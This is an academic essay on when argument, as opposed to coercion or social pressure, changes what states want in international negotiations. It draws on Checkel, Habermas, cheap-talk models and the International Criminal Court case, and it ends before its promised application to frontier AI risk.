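# When Argument Changes What States Want: Conditions for Persuasion in International Negotiations, and Whether Frontier AI Risk Meets Them

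## What does it mean to persuade a state?

A government's signature on a treaty does not show why it signed. One government might sign a ban on a weapon because a richer ally has promised it aid in return. Another might sign because nearly all the countries it regards as its equals have signed, and its diplomats do not want to stand apart. A third might sign because its officials heard the case against the weapon, compared it with what they knew, and came to agree with it. International relations scholars usually use "persuasion" to mean what happened in the third case, where argument changes what someone believes or wants without threats, payments or deception.

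### Coercion, acculturation and persuasion

*How to Influence States* (Goodman and Jinks, 2004) distinguishes three mechanisms by which states and institutions influence other states: coercion, persuasion and acculturation.

Goodman and Jinks first used "coercion" to mean the use of material rewards and punishments. This is broader than the ordinary meaning, since the government that took the aid faced no threat, and they later switched to the label "material inducement" in *Socializing States*. *Social Mechanisms to Promote International Human Rights* discusses a finer list of mechanisms that separates coercion from incentives and adds capacity-building, for governments that need help before they can follow a rule.

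Acculturation occurs when a government takes on the beliefs and habits of the states around it without weighing the merits of those habits or the material costs of adopting them. It does so because it is uncomfortable being out of step and wants status.

Goodman and Jinks (2005), in *International Law and State Socialization*, give the example of Britain and the Genocide Convention, taken from a study by the legal historian Brian Simpson. In 1948 the British government doubted that the world needed such a treaty, because genocide was already a crime under international law. No other state was so dismissive, and British officials began to find their position embarrassing. That December the attorney general, Hartley Shawcross, warned the foreign secretary that failing to vote for the text would put Britain "in a minority consisting of the Slav States and South Africa". Britain voted for it.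 In this account, the pressure came from the prospect of being grouped with those states. Nobody needed to convince the British that genocide was wrong, since they had accepted the prohibition throughout. Social pressure may not explain the vote entirely, though, because Shawcross also wrote that criticism of Britain for not voting for the text would in his view be justified, which suggests he had given some thought to the merits.

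Scholars disagree about how much the word "persuasion" should cover. Goodman and Jinks use it broadly, to include the strategic manipulation of rhetorical frames, or choosing whichever description of an issue will win assent. In *Why Comply?* (2001), the political scientist Jeffrey Checkel defines a narrower sense. He distinguishes manipulative persuasion, in which political elites typically try to influence a mass public with no real exchange between them, from argumentative persuasion, "a process of convincing someone through argument and principled debate", in which the listener has some freedom to refuse. The narrower sense is the useful one for asking whether reasons move governments, because clever framing can succeed regardless of how good the reasons are.

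### What lasts when the pressure stops

The routes differ most in what happens afterwards. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman studied this in individuals from the 1950s onwards, and *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) reviews the model he built. He called it compliance when a person goes along to win a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval, identification when they go along to keep up a relationship that forms part of how they see themselves, and internalisation when the new view fits values they already hold.

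Kelman's original experiment, published in 1958, used Black first-year college students. Each heard one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the 1954 Supreme Court decision on school segregation. The interviews presented the speaker as powerful (in control of things the students wanted), attractive, credible, or, for comparison, none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one with the speaker in mind and able to see their answers, one with him in mind but unable to see them, and one with him neither in mind nor able to see them. Students who had heard the powerful speaker showed a changed opinion only when he could see their answers. Those who had heard the attractive speaker showed it when they had him in mind, and those who had heard the credible speaker showed it on all three questionnaires.

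Applied to states, Kelman's model predicts that a government that signed a treaty for aid will keep to it as long as the donor keeps paying and can monitor what it does. A government that signed to stay in step with its peers will keep to it as long as it values its relationship with them. A government that was convinced will keep to it whenever the issue is relevant, whether or not anyone is watching, although Kelman adds that competing considerations sometimes win. The model applies only loosely to states, because a cabinet is very different from a student answering a questionnaire, and because Kelman's "compliance" includes seeking approval, which Goodman and Jinks would classify as acculturation.

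Goodman and Jinks also dispute part of the prediction. They agree that acculturation often produces public conformity without private acceptance, as when states ratify human rights treaties and write liberal constitutions, then govern much as before. But they argue that this conformity can deepen. Once a state ratifies a treaty, local campaigners can demand that it comply. Officials who have endorsed a rule in public find it awkward to be seen breaking it, and may adjust their beliefs to match their words. Other governments learn to discount empty ratifications, so the next state that wants the same credit has to do more to earn it.

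They even claim that change brought about by coercion or persuasion is harder to sustain without some acculturation. They cite only one sociological article from 1977 for this, so it is closer to a conjecture than a finding. It is still a reasonable conjecture about governments, because ministers take their convictions with them when they leave office, while the ministry's routines remain.

### Arguing and bargaining

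Persuasion is one possible result of arguing. Arguing means giving reasons that appeal to a standard both sides accept, such as scientific evidence, an earlier treaty or a shared norm (a common expectation about proper behaviour). In bargaining, the sides exchange demands, offers and threats while their aims stay fixed.

*Arguing and Bargaining in Multilateral Negotiations* (Ulbert, Risse and Müller, 2004) distinguishes bargaining, which involves only the two parties, from arguing, which also appeals to something outside them. A delegate who says "cut your emissions or we will tax your steel" needs the other side to believe the tax will follow. A delegate who says "these measurements show that you will miss the target you signed" needs the other side to accept the measurements and the target, and either party can check the claim against them. A threat therefore has to be credible, while a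 factual claim needs proof and a moral claim needs consistency and impartiality. Bargainers typically reach a compromise without changing what they want. Successful arguing typically leads to what Ulbert, Risse and Müller call a reasoned consensus, in which everyone supports the result for the same reasons.

These are ideal types. Ulbert and her co-authors found that neither pure form occurred often in actual talks, on subjects including child labour, land mines and climate change. Bargainers constantly justified their demands by appealing to accepted norms and common knowledge. The fact that negotiators give reasons is therefore weak evidence that those reasons have any effect.

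*Arguing and Persuasion in the European Convention* (Kleine and Risse 2005) makes the same point about the body that drafted a constitution for the European Union in 2002 and 2003. It defines arguing and persuasion together, as non-manipulative reason-giving that aims to alter people's choices and preferences "irrespective of their consideration of other actors' strategies". The quoted clause excludes threats, which alter choices by changing what the listener expects the other side to do next. A good argument would still have force if the listener expected the other side to do nothing.

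### Changing the means or changing the aim

A negotiation can change which policy a government favours without changing the outcome it wants. Suppose a fishing nation wants large catches for decades to come, and its negotiators arrive opposed to quotas. Marine biologists show them that the stock is close to collapse, and they go home in favour of quotas. Their preferences over strategies (how to get what they want) have changed, but their preferences over outcomes (what they ultimately want) have not. If they had also come to care about the livelihoods of a neighbouring country's fishermen, their preferences over outcomes would have changed too.

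Ulbert and colleagues count both a change in knowledge and information (the weak version) and a change in fundamental interests (the strong version) as effects of arguing. Checkel similarly distinguishes simple from complex learning, but focuses almost entirely on complex learning, in which interaction reshapes interests and identities.

Checkel's reason comes from a long dispute in his field. Rationalists explain what states do by calculations of cost and benefit, while constructivists hold that norms and social contact help shape what states want. Rationalists can accept that argument changes what a government does, since new information can change its beliefs, and therefore its strategy, without changing its aims. Checkel thinks that if constructivists can show only this, they have added little to rationalism.

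Both camps tend to understate how hard it is to separate a change in a state's aims from a change in its beliefs about how to achieve them. Checkel himself defines argumentative persuasion as changing attitudes about cause and effect, which is what happened to the fishing negotiators. Their aims reversed if described as "no quotas" but stayed the same if described as "plenty of fish." If aims are defined as broadly as "security" or "prosperity," observers will hardly ever see a government change them. A change in beliefs about means may be enough for a treaty, since it can lead a government to sign and keep an agreement it would otherwise have refused.

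### Who "the state" is

Goodman and Jinks write, "States, as such, are not socialized". Officials are, and a state's actions reflect how the relevant people inside it have been influenced. Who those people are, and how many of them have to change their minds, are open questions in each case.

International negotiators are usually delegates with specific instructions to advance their country's interests. Ulbert and her co-authors therefore chose multilateral negotiations as a hard case for arguing. If reasons have effects even there, they probably have them more widely in international affairs. Because delegates work under instructions, convincing one is only a start. The delegate has to report home, and somebody with authority has to rewrite the instructions. The treaty may then need the consent of other ministries or a parliament that did not hear the original argument.

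Britain's experience after 1948 shows how the chain can break. The government had voted for the Genocide Convention but still had to decide whether to join it. By 1955 a Foreign Office official was complaining that his department would have recommended joining long before if it had not met "solid obstruction" from the Home Office. The Home Office was willing to join with a reservation to protect political asylum, but the Foreign Office's legal adviser rejected any reservation. Both ministries would accept the treaty in some form, yet Britain stayed outside it for years. Saying that someone "persuaded Britain" at any point in this story would leave out most of what happened.

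### Why it matters for treaties

International law has no central enforcer, so most treaties depend on governments choosing to keep them. Scholars say a government complies when it follows a treaty's rules, whatever its motive, which is a broader sense of compliance than Kelman's. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes wrote in 1995 that persuasion was the "principal engine" of compliance. Checkel thinks this is overstated. He argues that persuasion often doesn't occur, and that sanctions and self-interest then explain what governments do.

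The answer affects how to design a treaty. If the Chayeses are right, negotiators should concentrate on reporting duties and review meetings where governments have to explain themselves. If states respond mainly to costs and benefits, negotiators should concentrate on money and inspections. Goodman and Jinks make a related point about human rights treaties, whose designers must decide whether to set conditions for membership, how precise to make the obligations, and how to enforce them. They argue that the best choices depend on which mechanism the treaty relies on, and that different mechanisms call for conflicting choices.

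Checkel's own response was to ask when persuasion works. A circumstance in which a causal claim should hold, and outside which nobody expects it to, is a scope condition. With scope conditions in hand one can judge in advance whether an issue is a good candidate for argument, be it citizenship law or frontier AI risk (the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose AI systems, through misuse, accident or loss of human control). Checkel took five from research in social psychology and communications. Argument is more likely to persuade, he proposed, when:

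1. the listener is in a new and uncertain environment, because the issue is new, a crisis has broken out or a policy has failed badly, and so has a motive to study new information;
2. the listener has few settled beliefs that contradict the message (Checkel calls such a listener a novice);
3. the speaker is an authoritative member of a group that the listener belongs to or wants to join;
4. the speaker reasons with the listener and does not lecture or make demands;
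5. the exchange takes place in a private, insulated setting with little politics in it.

He called these hypotheses preliminary. The psychological research behind them had developed one experiment at a time, contradicted itself in places, and did little to establish where its findings stop applying. His two cases, citizenship policy in Germany and Ukraine, could show that the hypotheses were plausible but could not separate the effects of five conditions. He also warned that persuasion is not always good, since groupthink, in which a close-knit group talks itself into a bad decision, looks much like persuasion.

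A rationalist could easily accept the conditions about uncertainty and novices, because people with weak prior beliefs should learn more from new information whoever supplies it. Checkel's distinctive claim is that the speaker, the manner and the setting also matter. The condition about group membership fits his definition of persuasion least well. An official who accepts a view because it comes from a senior figure in a group he hopes to join may have weighed the argument and found it good, or he may equally be doing what Kelman called identification and Goodman and Jinks called acculturation.

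## How could an argument change what a government wants?

Checkel's conditions don't explain why any of them should matter. A respected speaker, for example, might persuade because respect makes people listen more closely, or because he has usually been right before. Keohane (2010), in *Stephen Krasner*, called persuasion an "important but under-theorized concept". Scholars still use separate accounts of it from the philosophy of language, social psychology and the economics of information.

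### Arguing in Habermas's sense

The philosophical account comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He said the problem that moved him was how a fragile social life, which keeps tearing apart, can succeed (quoted in Müller-Doohm 2026, *Gegenwartstheorie*). Part of his answer, in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), was that people can use language to coordinate without force. Someone who makes a serious statement claims that it is true, that it is right by norms the listener can accept, and that he means it. Habermas called these validity claims. The listener may challenge any of them, and the speaker is then obliged to give a reason.

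Suppose a delegate tells a neighbouring country that its power stations are killing his country's forests and it should fit filters. The neighbour can reply that drought killed the trees, which challenges the truth of the statement. It can ask why it should pay to protect someone else's forests, which challenges its rightness. Or it can point out that the delegate's country manufactures filters, which challenges his sincerity. Measurements might settle what killed the trees, and a treaty on cross-border pollution that both countries have signed might settle who should pay. But argument alone cannot prove sincerity. Habermas thought a speaker could show it only by acting consistently with his words, for instance if his country had already fitted filters to its own chimneys.

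An argument like this relies on what the listener already accepts. If the neighbour trusts the measurements and stands by the treaty, it can reject the conclusion only by also rejecting one of those. It is persuaded when it would rather change its position on filters.

Harald Müller brought the idea into German international relations in a 1994 article that set off several years of dispute. According to Deitelhoff's *Billiges Gerede und leeres Geschwätz* (2017), Müller accused rationalists of leaving a logical gap. They could explain why selfish states would want to cooperate, since states gain from cooperation. But on their own assumptions, each state would break an agreement as soon as it could gain more by doing so, and with nobody above them to punish cheats, stable cooperation should be rare. Because it is in fact common, Müller concluded that states must be able to change their interests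 by talking.

The gap is narrower than he suggested. States that deal with each other year after year can keep a bargain because cheating now would lose them cooperation later, as game theorists had worked out well before 1994. A better reason to take Habermas seriously is that governments often don't know what they want from a treaty on an unfamiliar subject until they have discussed it.

Risse (2000), in *Let's Argue!*, introduced the German debate to English-speaking readers. He added arguing to two ways of acting that scholars already recognised. A government may weigh consequences and choose the option that best serves its interests, or it may follow rules and do what others expect of a state like itself. The first approach takes the government's interests as given and the second takes the rule as given, but a government that argues treats both as open to challenge. Risse (2004), in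 *Global Governance and Communicative Action*, described arguing as a way of learning, in which participants take in new information, reconsider their interests in light of facts and moral claims, and judge together whether a norm deserves acceptance.

*Let's Argue!* predicts more arguing when governments are unsure of their interests or even their identity, when they know little about the situation and its rules, and when seemingly irreconcilable differences keep them from the best solution to a problem they all recognise. It also predicts that arguing will increase the influence of small states and campaign groups, which have few material resources to bargain with.

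### Do diplomats share enough to argue?

Two sides can argue in this sense only if they share a background of knowledge and norms to appeal to, which Habermas called the lifeworld. They must also treat each other as equals, so that the better argument can win no matter who makes it.

Otto Keck objected in 1995 that diplomats come from such different cultures that they have no common lifeworld. Deitelhoff reviews other critics, who think that theorists of arguing overlook power. Governments with more money and expertise can more easily join the discussion, and the established way of talking about an issue tends to shut out positions that do not fit it.

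Ulbert and colleagues, including Müller and Risse, answered Keck with evidence from their case studies. Diplomats in these negotiations regularly replied to each other's arguments, which they could hardly have done if they had nothing in common. The team suggested that international institutions provide a substitute lifeworld, made up of earlier treaties, agreed procedures and a history of dealing with each other. If so, arguing should work best where institutions are dense, and it should be harder on a subject without treaties or settled procedures. This answers Keck only in part, because two diplomats can reply to each other's points while each judges the exchange by his own standards.

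Müller (2017), in *Grenzen der Logiken und Logik der Grenzen*, instead argued that fairness, reciprocity and loyalty to the government that sent them form the normative part of the diplomats' lifeworld. He regards the sense of fairness as biological, citing experiments in which it affects how people divide things. Delegates from very different cultures should therefore all have it, even though they disagree widely about what is fair in a given case.

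This preserves the shared background but somewhat weakens the original theory. Bargainers care about fairness too, so Müller now sees arguing and bargaining as different mixtures of norms and self-interest. It is also odd to include loyalty in a foundation for arguing, because a loyal delegate is not free to accept whichever argument is better.

He also rejects a distinction that many in the debate relied on, that arguing brings in a third party and bargaining does not. A judge or an audience is a third party because it decides for itself who argued better. A treaty is not, because the two delegates have to interpret it themselves and may read it differently. Risse (2017) conceded this point in *Reden ist (immer noch) nicht billig*. The point weakens the claim that agreed texts and shared evidence can settle a dispute between governments when nobody has the job of applying them.

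Defenders of the theory require something weaker than equal power between governments. Deitelhoff lists the conditions later researchers looked for, including equal access to the talks, procedures in which nobody gives orders, shared standards for judging arguments, and a large role for expertise. Researchers could not observe whether a negotiator sincerely sought the truth, so they asked instead which settings make arguments effective. Deitelhoff's article with Müller, *Theoretical Paradise – Empirically Lost?* (2005), is part of this shift. Ulbert and colleagues found powerful governments moving towards the arguments of weaker ones in several of their cases, and Risse points to the influence of the Marshall Islands on the Paris climate agreement.

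Even a powerful government that comes to talks only to get its way can come under pressure to accept a conclusion it dislikes. Its delegate has to give reasons to influence the talks, because repeating the same lines gets him nowhere. To keep other delegates listening, he has to answer their objections and appear open to correction. By then he is on record as accepting certain facts and principles, and if somebody draws an unwelcome conclusion from them, he must accept it or look insincere. Ulbert and colleagues use Risse's term for this, "argumentative entrapment".

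A delegate who hears an argument may come to believe its conclusion. He may also give way without being persuaded, only because he has no reply he can defend in public, which some scholars call rhetorical coercion. Deitelhoff worries that research on effective arguments may mostly capture cases where people are caught saying things they don't mean, and miss the arguments that bind them.

All this explains fairly well how a government could change its mind about a fact or about which rule applies, but a change in its ultimate aims is harder to explain. Franz Dietrich and Christian List, whose work Risse mentions, have extended rational-choice theory to cover such a change. In their model, people prefer one outcome to another because of the features they count as reasons, and they may start to count a feature they previously ignored. The fishing nation that comes to care about its neighbour's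 fishermen would be an example, since it need not have learned any new fact. The model shows that such a change makes sense, but not whether negotiators ever bring one about. *Deliberation in negotiations* (Risse and Kleine 2010) still described the conditions under which arguments affect preferences as the new frontier for constructivist research. Eriksen, who built another reason-based model of political decisions, holds that it can explain decisions but not predict them.

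### The message, the speaker and the listener

Social psychologists start with how the listener thinks. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist who has studied Chinese officials in security institutions, applied social psychology to diplomacy in *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments* (2001). He distinguished three routes to persuasion.

One route to persuasion is through the content of the message. The listener compares the new claim with what he knows, works through the evidence against his own view, and changes his position. This takes effort, so people do it mainly when the matter is important to them and they have the time and knowledge to follow the argument.

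An argument can also persuade because of the listener's relation to the speaker. A listener who likes the speaker, regards him as an authority or belongs to the same group takes this as a sign that the message is sound and may accept it without much examination.

The third route concerns the listener's own traits, though these only affect how easily the other two work on him. He will resist if his view is tied to many of his other beliefs or if he is anxious to look consistent. A delegate under tight instructions is less free to change his mind.

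Johnston used these routes to predict which institutions would persuade their members. He thought persuasion was most likely in small bodies that meet to discuss a problem and reach consensus, where delegates have some independence from their capitals and recognise certain colleagues as authorities. People in a small group get to know each other and can follow an argument through several meetings, and a delegate with some independence can act on a change of mind. In large bodies where members watch each other's votes, he expected praise and shame to matter more, changing what governments do in public without changing what their officials believe.

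For Habermas, someone who accepts a conclusion because of who stated it has not responded to the argument at all. Johnston counts this as persuasion as long as the listener comes to believe the conclusion privately. Relying on a speaker can be sensible, as when an official who cannot follow the chemistry of the ozone layer trusts a chemist. But listeners also respond to a speaker's charm or membership of the right group, which have no bearing on the chemistry, and Johnston's account includes these cases too.

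### Information from a government with interests of its own

Rationalists hold that argument can change a government's beliefs but not its aims. Walsh (2005), in *Persuasion in International Politics*, inferred from this that a speaker can persuade only if the listener thinks the speaker knows more and has reason to be honest.

A speaker may know more because it has better facts, for example from reconnaissance satellites. It may also have better judgement about something that nobody can observe directly, such as a third country's intentions. In that case, the listener will look at how the speaker's past predictions turned out. The listener will also ask what the speaker stands to gain. The most credible speaker wants the same outcome as the listener, and it can prove this by making a sacrifice that a state with other aims would not make.

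Governments can want the same outcome without having the same values. Walsh gives the example of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, which both wanted to divide Eastern Europe in 1939. He concludes that the United States might sometimes persuade governments it regards as enemies, provided it knows something they do not and shares an interest with them, such as avoiding a war that would destroy both sides.

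Walsh's test case was the North Atlantic Treaty. British leaders had pressed the United States since the end of the war to take a harder line towards the Soviet Union, but American officials resisted while they still hoped for a settlement with Moscow. In December 1947 the four-power talks on Germany collapsed, and American officials no longer knew what would work. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, proposed a "spiritual federation of the west" to the American secretary of state, George Marshall, who found it too vague. In January 1948 Bevin proposed a plain military alliance instead, and Marshall was more receptive. Memoranda from Marshall's staff repeated Bevin's arguments. Britain's earlier warnings about Soviet intentions now looked correct, and Walsh thinks this gave its officials their authority.

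The Americans still suspected that the Europeans wanted someone else to pay for their defence. Robert Lovett, the undersecretary of state, complained that Britain was asking them "to pour concrete before we see the blueprints". On 17 March Britain signed the Brussels Pact, a mutual defence treaty with France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. It also changed its war plans so that British troops would fight on the continent instead of withdrawing. By 1 April, in secret talks at the Pentagon, an American negotiator had agreed to work towards a North Atlantic alliance.

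Walsh relies on the timing of the change in American policy. Britain and America shared democratic values and consulted each other closely throughout, so neither fact can explain why the policy changed that spring. The version of Bevin's argument that appealed to common values also failed.

The case is less clear-cut than Walsh suggests. American officials told Britain what they needed to see before they would commit themselves, and Britain supplied it, which looks much like bargaining. Events may also have influenced the American decision. Walsh replies that many of the alarming Soviet moves came after it. That is true of the Berlin crisis, which began in June, but the communist takeover in Czechoslovakia came in late February. A factor can also be necessary even if it stays constant, and Walsh himself allows that Britain's easy access to Washington may have helped.

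In 2010 Christian Grobe took the rationalist claim further with his functional persuasion theory. He held that an argument shifts a government's bargaining position only by changing its beliefs, and that constructivists are wrong to interpret such shifts as new preferences. This claim is hard to refute with evidence if rationalists can define a government's aims as broadly as "security".

### How much can a biased speaker convey?

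Walsh treats credibility as something a speaker has or lacks, though he adds that it comes in degrees. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel had worked out those degrees for cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). *Cheap talk and strategic communication* (Heller, 2026) describes cheap talk as messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener cannot verify.

In the simplest version, one government, the speaker, knows how severe a danger is, and another, the listener, has to decide how strongly to act. Severity is a number m between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants its action y to match the severity, and loses (y − m)². The speaker wants somewhat more action, by an amount b called its bias, and loses (y − m − b)². The listener knows b, so it knows how strong the speaker's incentive to exaggerate is. If it learns nothing from the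 speaker, it chooses y = 0.5, the average severity.

The speaker cannot credibly report the exact severity, however small the bias b is. If b were 0.1 and the listener believed whatever it heard, a speaker who knew that the severity was 0.3 would say 0.4. The listener, expecting this, would subtract 0.1, so the speaker would say 0.5, and so on.

Vaguer messages can survive. Let the speaker say "mild" when severity is below some cutoff x, and "severe" when it is above. On hearing "mild" the listener acts in the middle of the lower range, at x/2. On hearing "severe" it acts in the middle of the upper range, at (1 + x)/2. The speaker will use the words honestly only if, at the cutoff itself, it has no preference between them. Its ideal action there, x + b, must therefore lie halfway between the listener's two actions:

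x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2] = 1/4 + x/2

This gives x = 1/2 − 2b. The cutoff is above zero only if b is below 1/4, so a speaker with a larger bias cannot send two credible messages.

With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the listener's action is 0.15 after hearing "mild" and 0.65 after hearing "severe". A speaker who knows that the severity is 0.2 would like an action of 0.3. Since 0.15 is much closer to that than 0.65 is, the speaker truthfully says "mild". It would exaggerate slightly if it could, but with only two messages, the only exaggeration available is too large.

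With b = 0.3 the formula gives a cutoff of −0.1, which is impossible. Even a speaker that knows there is no danger wants an action of 0.3. If "mild" led to an action of 0 and "severe" to an action of 0.5, it would say "severe", because 0.5 is closer to what it wants, and it would say the same in every other case. The listener therefore learns nothing from the message and acts at 0.5. This hurts the speaker too, because it cannot convince the listener when the severity really is 0.9. On average, it would do better if it could bind itself to tell the truth.

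"Mild" is more useful to the listener than "severe". With b = 0.1, a listener who hears "severe" learns only that severity is between 0.3 and 1, and raises its action from 0.5 to 0.65. If it hears "mild", it learns that severity is between 0 and 0.3, and lowers its action to 0.15. An alarmist's reassurance is more informative than his alarm because he gives it only when the danger is small enough to overcome his leaning. Similarly, when a government is known to play dangers down, its rare warnings deserve the most attention.

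A smaller bias allows finer distinctions. At b = 0.05 the speaker can credibly distinguish three levels of severity, with cutoffs at about 0.13 and 0.47. If the two sides want exactly the same thing, it can report the precise severity. Even with little or no bias, though, a listener that expects only noise will ignore every message. The speaker then has no reason to choose its words carefully, which confirms the listener's expectation.

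The model also leaves out what most people would call an argument, because the listener can examine only the speaker's motives. Walsh cites the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, who concluded that a speaker with different aims can still persuade if a neutral expert can verify what he says, or if he faces a penalty for lying. Walsh thinks international politics rarely offers either, since no authority stands above states. That seems too pessimistic about verification, because a government can give another country's measurements to its own scientists. Once they have confirmed the numbers, the supplier's motives matter much less. Habermas's claim to truth then applies to the part of the message the listener can check, and the economists' concern with bias applies to the part it has to take on trust.

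### Where the accounts disagree

All three accounts predict more persuasion when governments are uncertain, so evidence that uncertainty helps cannot show which account is right. They differ on the kind of uncertainty that matters. Walsh focuses on uncertainty about which policy will work, while Johnston focuses on how firmly the listener holds his existing attitudes. Risse goes further, to uncertainty about what the government's interests are.

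Johnston, Walsh and Habermas disagree more sharply about which speakers persuade. Suppose a close ally and an old rival each make the same claim to a government that cannot check it. The ally would gain if the government acted on the claim, while the rival wants the same outcome as the government. Johnston's account implies that the ally should be more persuasive, because the government likes and trusts it. Walsh's account implies that the rival should be more persuasive, so long as it seems well informed. If the government could check the claim, a follower of Habermas would expect the speaker's identity to matter little, whereas Johnston would still expect the ally to have some advantage.

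Scholars also disagree about the setting, as Walsh points out. Those who follow Habermas expect arguing to work best in front of an audience, which can judge who argued better and whose presence harms a delegate who dodges a question. Those who draw on social psychology expect more from private talks, where a delegate can drop a position without losing face. Neither of Walsh's own two conditions concerns the setting, so on his account privacy should help only if it makes the speaker better informed or more believable.

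The remaining disagreement is over what an argument changes. Walsh proposes that his theory cover beliefs about means and that constructivist theories cover ideas of right and wrong. In principle, one could tell the two kinds of change apart by how a government responds to new facts. If a better survey showed that the fishing nation's stock was healthy after all, the nation should go back to opposing quotas, unless it had also come to care about the fishermen across the border.

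## How can persuasion be told apart from pressure and pretence?

A delegate who has changed his mind may cast the same vote and give the same speech as one who has run out of replies. Nobody can observe their motives directly, and the papers that would help, such as cabinet minutes and instructions to delegations, usually stay closed for decades.

Delegates also have reasons to misreport their motives. One who gave in to pressure would rather say that the argument convinced him, since that sounds better than defeat. One who was persuaded may tell his parliament that he held out for concessions, because voters expect them. A scholar who takes official statements at face value will therefore find persuasion in some cases where there was none and overlook it in others.

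### Signs of a change of mind

Checkel proposed comparing the reasons a person gives in different settings. Someone who only pretended to agree, he argued, would probably explain himself differently to different audiences. Someone who had copied another country's policy to save effort would have little to say to anyone about its merits. Kelman's questionnaires relied on similar logic, but he controlled who saw the answers, whereas a diplomat who talks to a researcher knows that his words may be published.

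Repeat interviews reduce this problem. Checkel planned to interview people more than once and to compare their answers with public records and private documents. People who have retired, or whose government has lost office, have less reason to repeat the official account. The most useful interview is one held before the talks, because people tend to forget how far their views have moved. Researchers rarely get one, since they usually choose a negotiation to study after it has produced an interesting result.

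Moravcsik (2001), in *Bringing Constructivist Integration Theory Out of the Clouds*, doubts that consistency proves much. In his experience, opportunists are often the best at inventing a plausible ideology to justify what they do. He cites Robert Putnam's 1973 book on British and Italian politicians as evidence that people who can state coherent principles do not reliably act on them.

His main example is Charles de Gaulle, the French president. De Gaulle's associates and foreign leaders believed that his policy towards Europe served a grand geopolitical vision, and Moravcsik thinks de Gaulle believed this too. But Moravcsik argues that the policy followed French commercial interests, which de Gaulle's predecessors and successors also pursued, and that the vision was flexible enough to fit those interests. De Gaulle would therefore have passed any test of sincerity, and interviews have the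 same limit, since they can help to establish that a person holds a view but not that the view affected policy.

Deitelhoff looks for governments that change their justification along with their position. A government that signs a treaty for money or under threat can go on saying that the treaty is a bad idea. If it starts to support the treaty for reasons it used to reject, argument becomes a better explanation. That explanation is still far from certain, because a government can easily give reasons it doesn't believe, and one that wants credit for joining the majority will repeat the majority's reasons when it adopts its position.

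Researchers also try to rule out other causes. They check whether anyone paid the government or promised it something on another issue, whether a stronger state pressured it, and whether an election or a lobby at home changed what it wanted. If they find none of these, they infer that the government was persuaded. This works only if their list is complete. Fear of looking bad is especially easy to miss because it does not show up in aid budgets or trade figures.

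### The International Criminal Court

*The Discursive Process of Legalization* (Deitelhoff 2009) applies these tests to the creation of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. *Deliberating CFSP* (Deitelhoff 2008) traces the idea to Gustave Moynier, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, who proposed such a court in 1872 and attracted almost no support. In 1994 the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts who draft treaties for the United Nations, completed a plan for a fairly weak court. Governments discussed it in New York from 1995 and finished the treaty at a conference in Rome in July 1998.

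They disagreed most about how independent the court should be:

- whether the prosecutor could open an investigation on his own initiative, or had to wait for a request from a government or the UN Security Council;
- whether a state that joined would automatically accept the court's jurisdiction, or could choose which crimes to accept it for;
- whether the Security Council, where five powers have a veto, could keep the court away from a case.

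If governments mainly protect their own freedom of action, it is hard to explain why they would agree to a strong court that might one day try their soldiers or ministers. To find out whether argument had persuaded them, Deitelhoff coded the speeches that states gave in the negotiations from 1994 to 1998, recording the position each speech took and how the speaker justified it. She also conducted twelve interviews.

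Of the positions she coded, 16% of 25 favoured an independent prosecutor in 1996, and 80% of 86 did in 1998. Support for automatic jurisdiction rose from 28% to 73%, while support for limiting the Security Council's control fell from 54% to 47%.

The justifications changed as well. Early in the talks, governments mostly discussed how to protect their sovereignty from the court. Later, many more discussed what the court would need to be independent and do justice. Deitelhoff gives much of the credit to a group of "like-minded" states, most of them small or middle-sized, and to a coalition of campaign groups. Between the sessions in New York, supporters of the court held regional conferences, where officials from governments with little expertise in international criminal law could go through the draft at length. African governments, for example, ended a meeting in Dakar in February 1998 by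 calling for an independent and effective court. In Rome, 120 states voted for the treaty and 7 against, with 21 abstentions.

The case meets the tests fairly well. Positions and justifications changed together, moving towards those of the small states and campaigners, who had little means of paying or threatening anyone. The most powerful government in the negotiations failed to get the weaker court it wanted.

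The percentages are weaker evidence that states changed their minds than they seem, though, because different states spoke in different years. If each figure counts one position per state, 4 states favoured an independent prosecutor in 1996 and 21 did not, while in 1998 about 69 did and 17 did not. If all 25 of the original states spoke again in 1998, 61 newcomers joined them. Had every newcomer favoured an independent prosecutor all along, only four of the original sceptics would have needed to change sides to produce the 1998 figure. If some of the sceptics did not speak in 1998, perhaps none changed sides.

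The figures on the Security Council make this extreme case less likely. Newcomers who had always wanted a strong court would presumably have wanted it to be independent of the Council, so support for that independence would have risen too. But the figures are also consistent with a bargain in which supporters of the court made concessions on the issues that mattered most to the Council's permanent members. The final treaty lets the Council suspend a case for twelve months at a time.

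Deitelhoff was the only coder, so we can't tell whether another reader would have sorted the speeches the same way. This matters more for the justifications than for the positions. It is usually clear whether a speech supports an independent prosecutor, but one speech can appeal to both sovereignty and justice, and the coder who decided which dominated already knew the hypothesis. Twelve interviews are also few for a conference that some 160 states attended.

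A change of government can also look like persuasion. Britain and France, both permanent members of the Security Council, got new governments in 1997. Labour had promised a more ethical foreign policy, and Britain joined the like-minded group before the Rome conference. Voters had replaced the people who had to decide, which is different from persuading those already in office. France gave its support late, after negotiators had added a clause that lets a new member refuse the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals for seven years. That looks like a concession in exchange for a vote.

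The United States voted against the treaty. It kept far more troops abroad than any other country and had many lawyers who knew the subject, and four years of argument did not persuade it. Any persuasion at Rome probably happened among governments that had less at stake and had thought less about the question beforehand.

*Deliberating CFSP*, Deitelhoff's paper on the European Union's (EU's) Common Foreign and Security Policy, gives a more mixed account. It finds that EU members hardly had a coherent policy during the negotiations. Their interests were in some cases far apart, and the Rome treaty was a compromise they could all accept. Deitelhoff thinks deliberation among them strengthened their agreement afterwards. On this account, some of the court's most important supporters signed because of bargaining, and any persuasion came later.

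### Cornered by one's own words

Deitelhoff's critics can accept nearly all her evidence and still deny that anyone changed their mind. The best-known study of how this could happen is about the EU's decision to admit the former communist countries of Central and Eastern Europe. *The Community Trap* (Schimmelfennig, 2001) begins by showing that the decision made little sense as a bargain.

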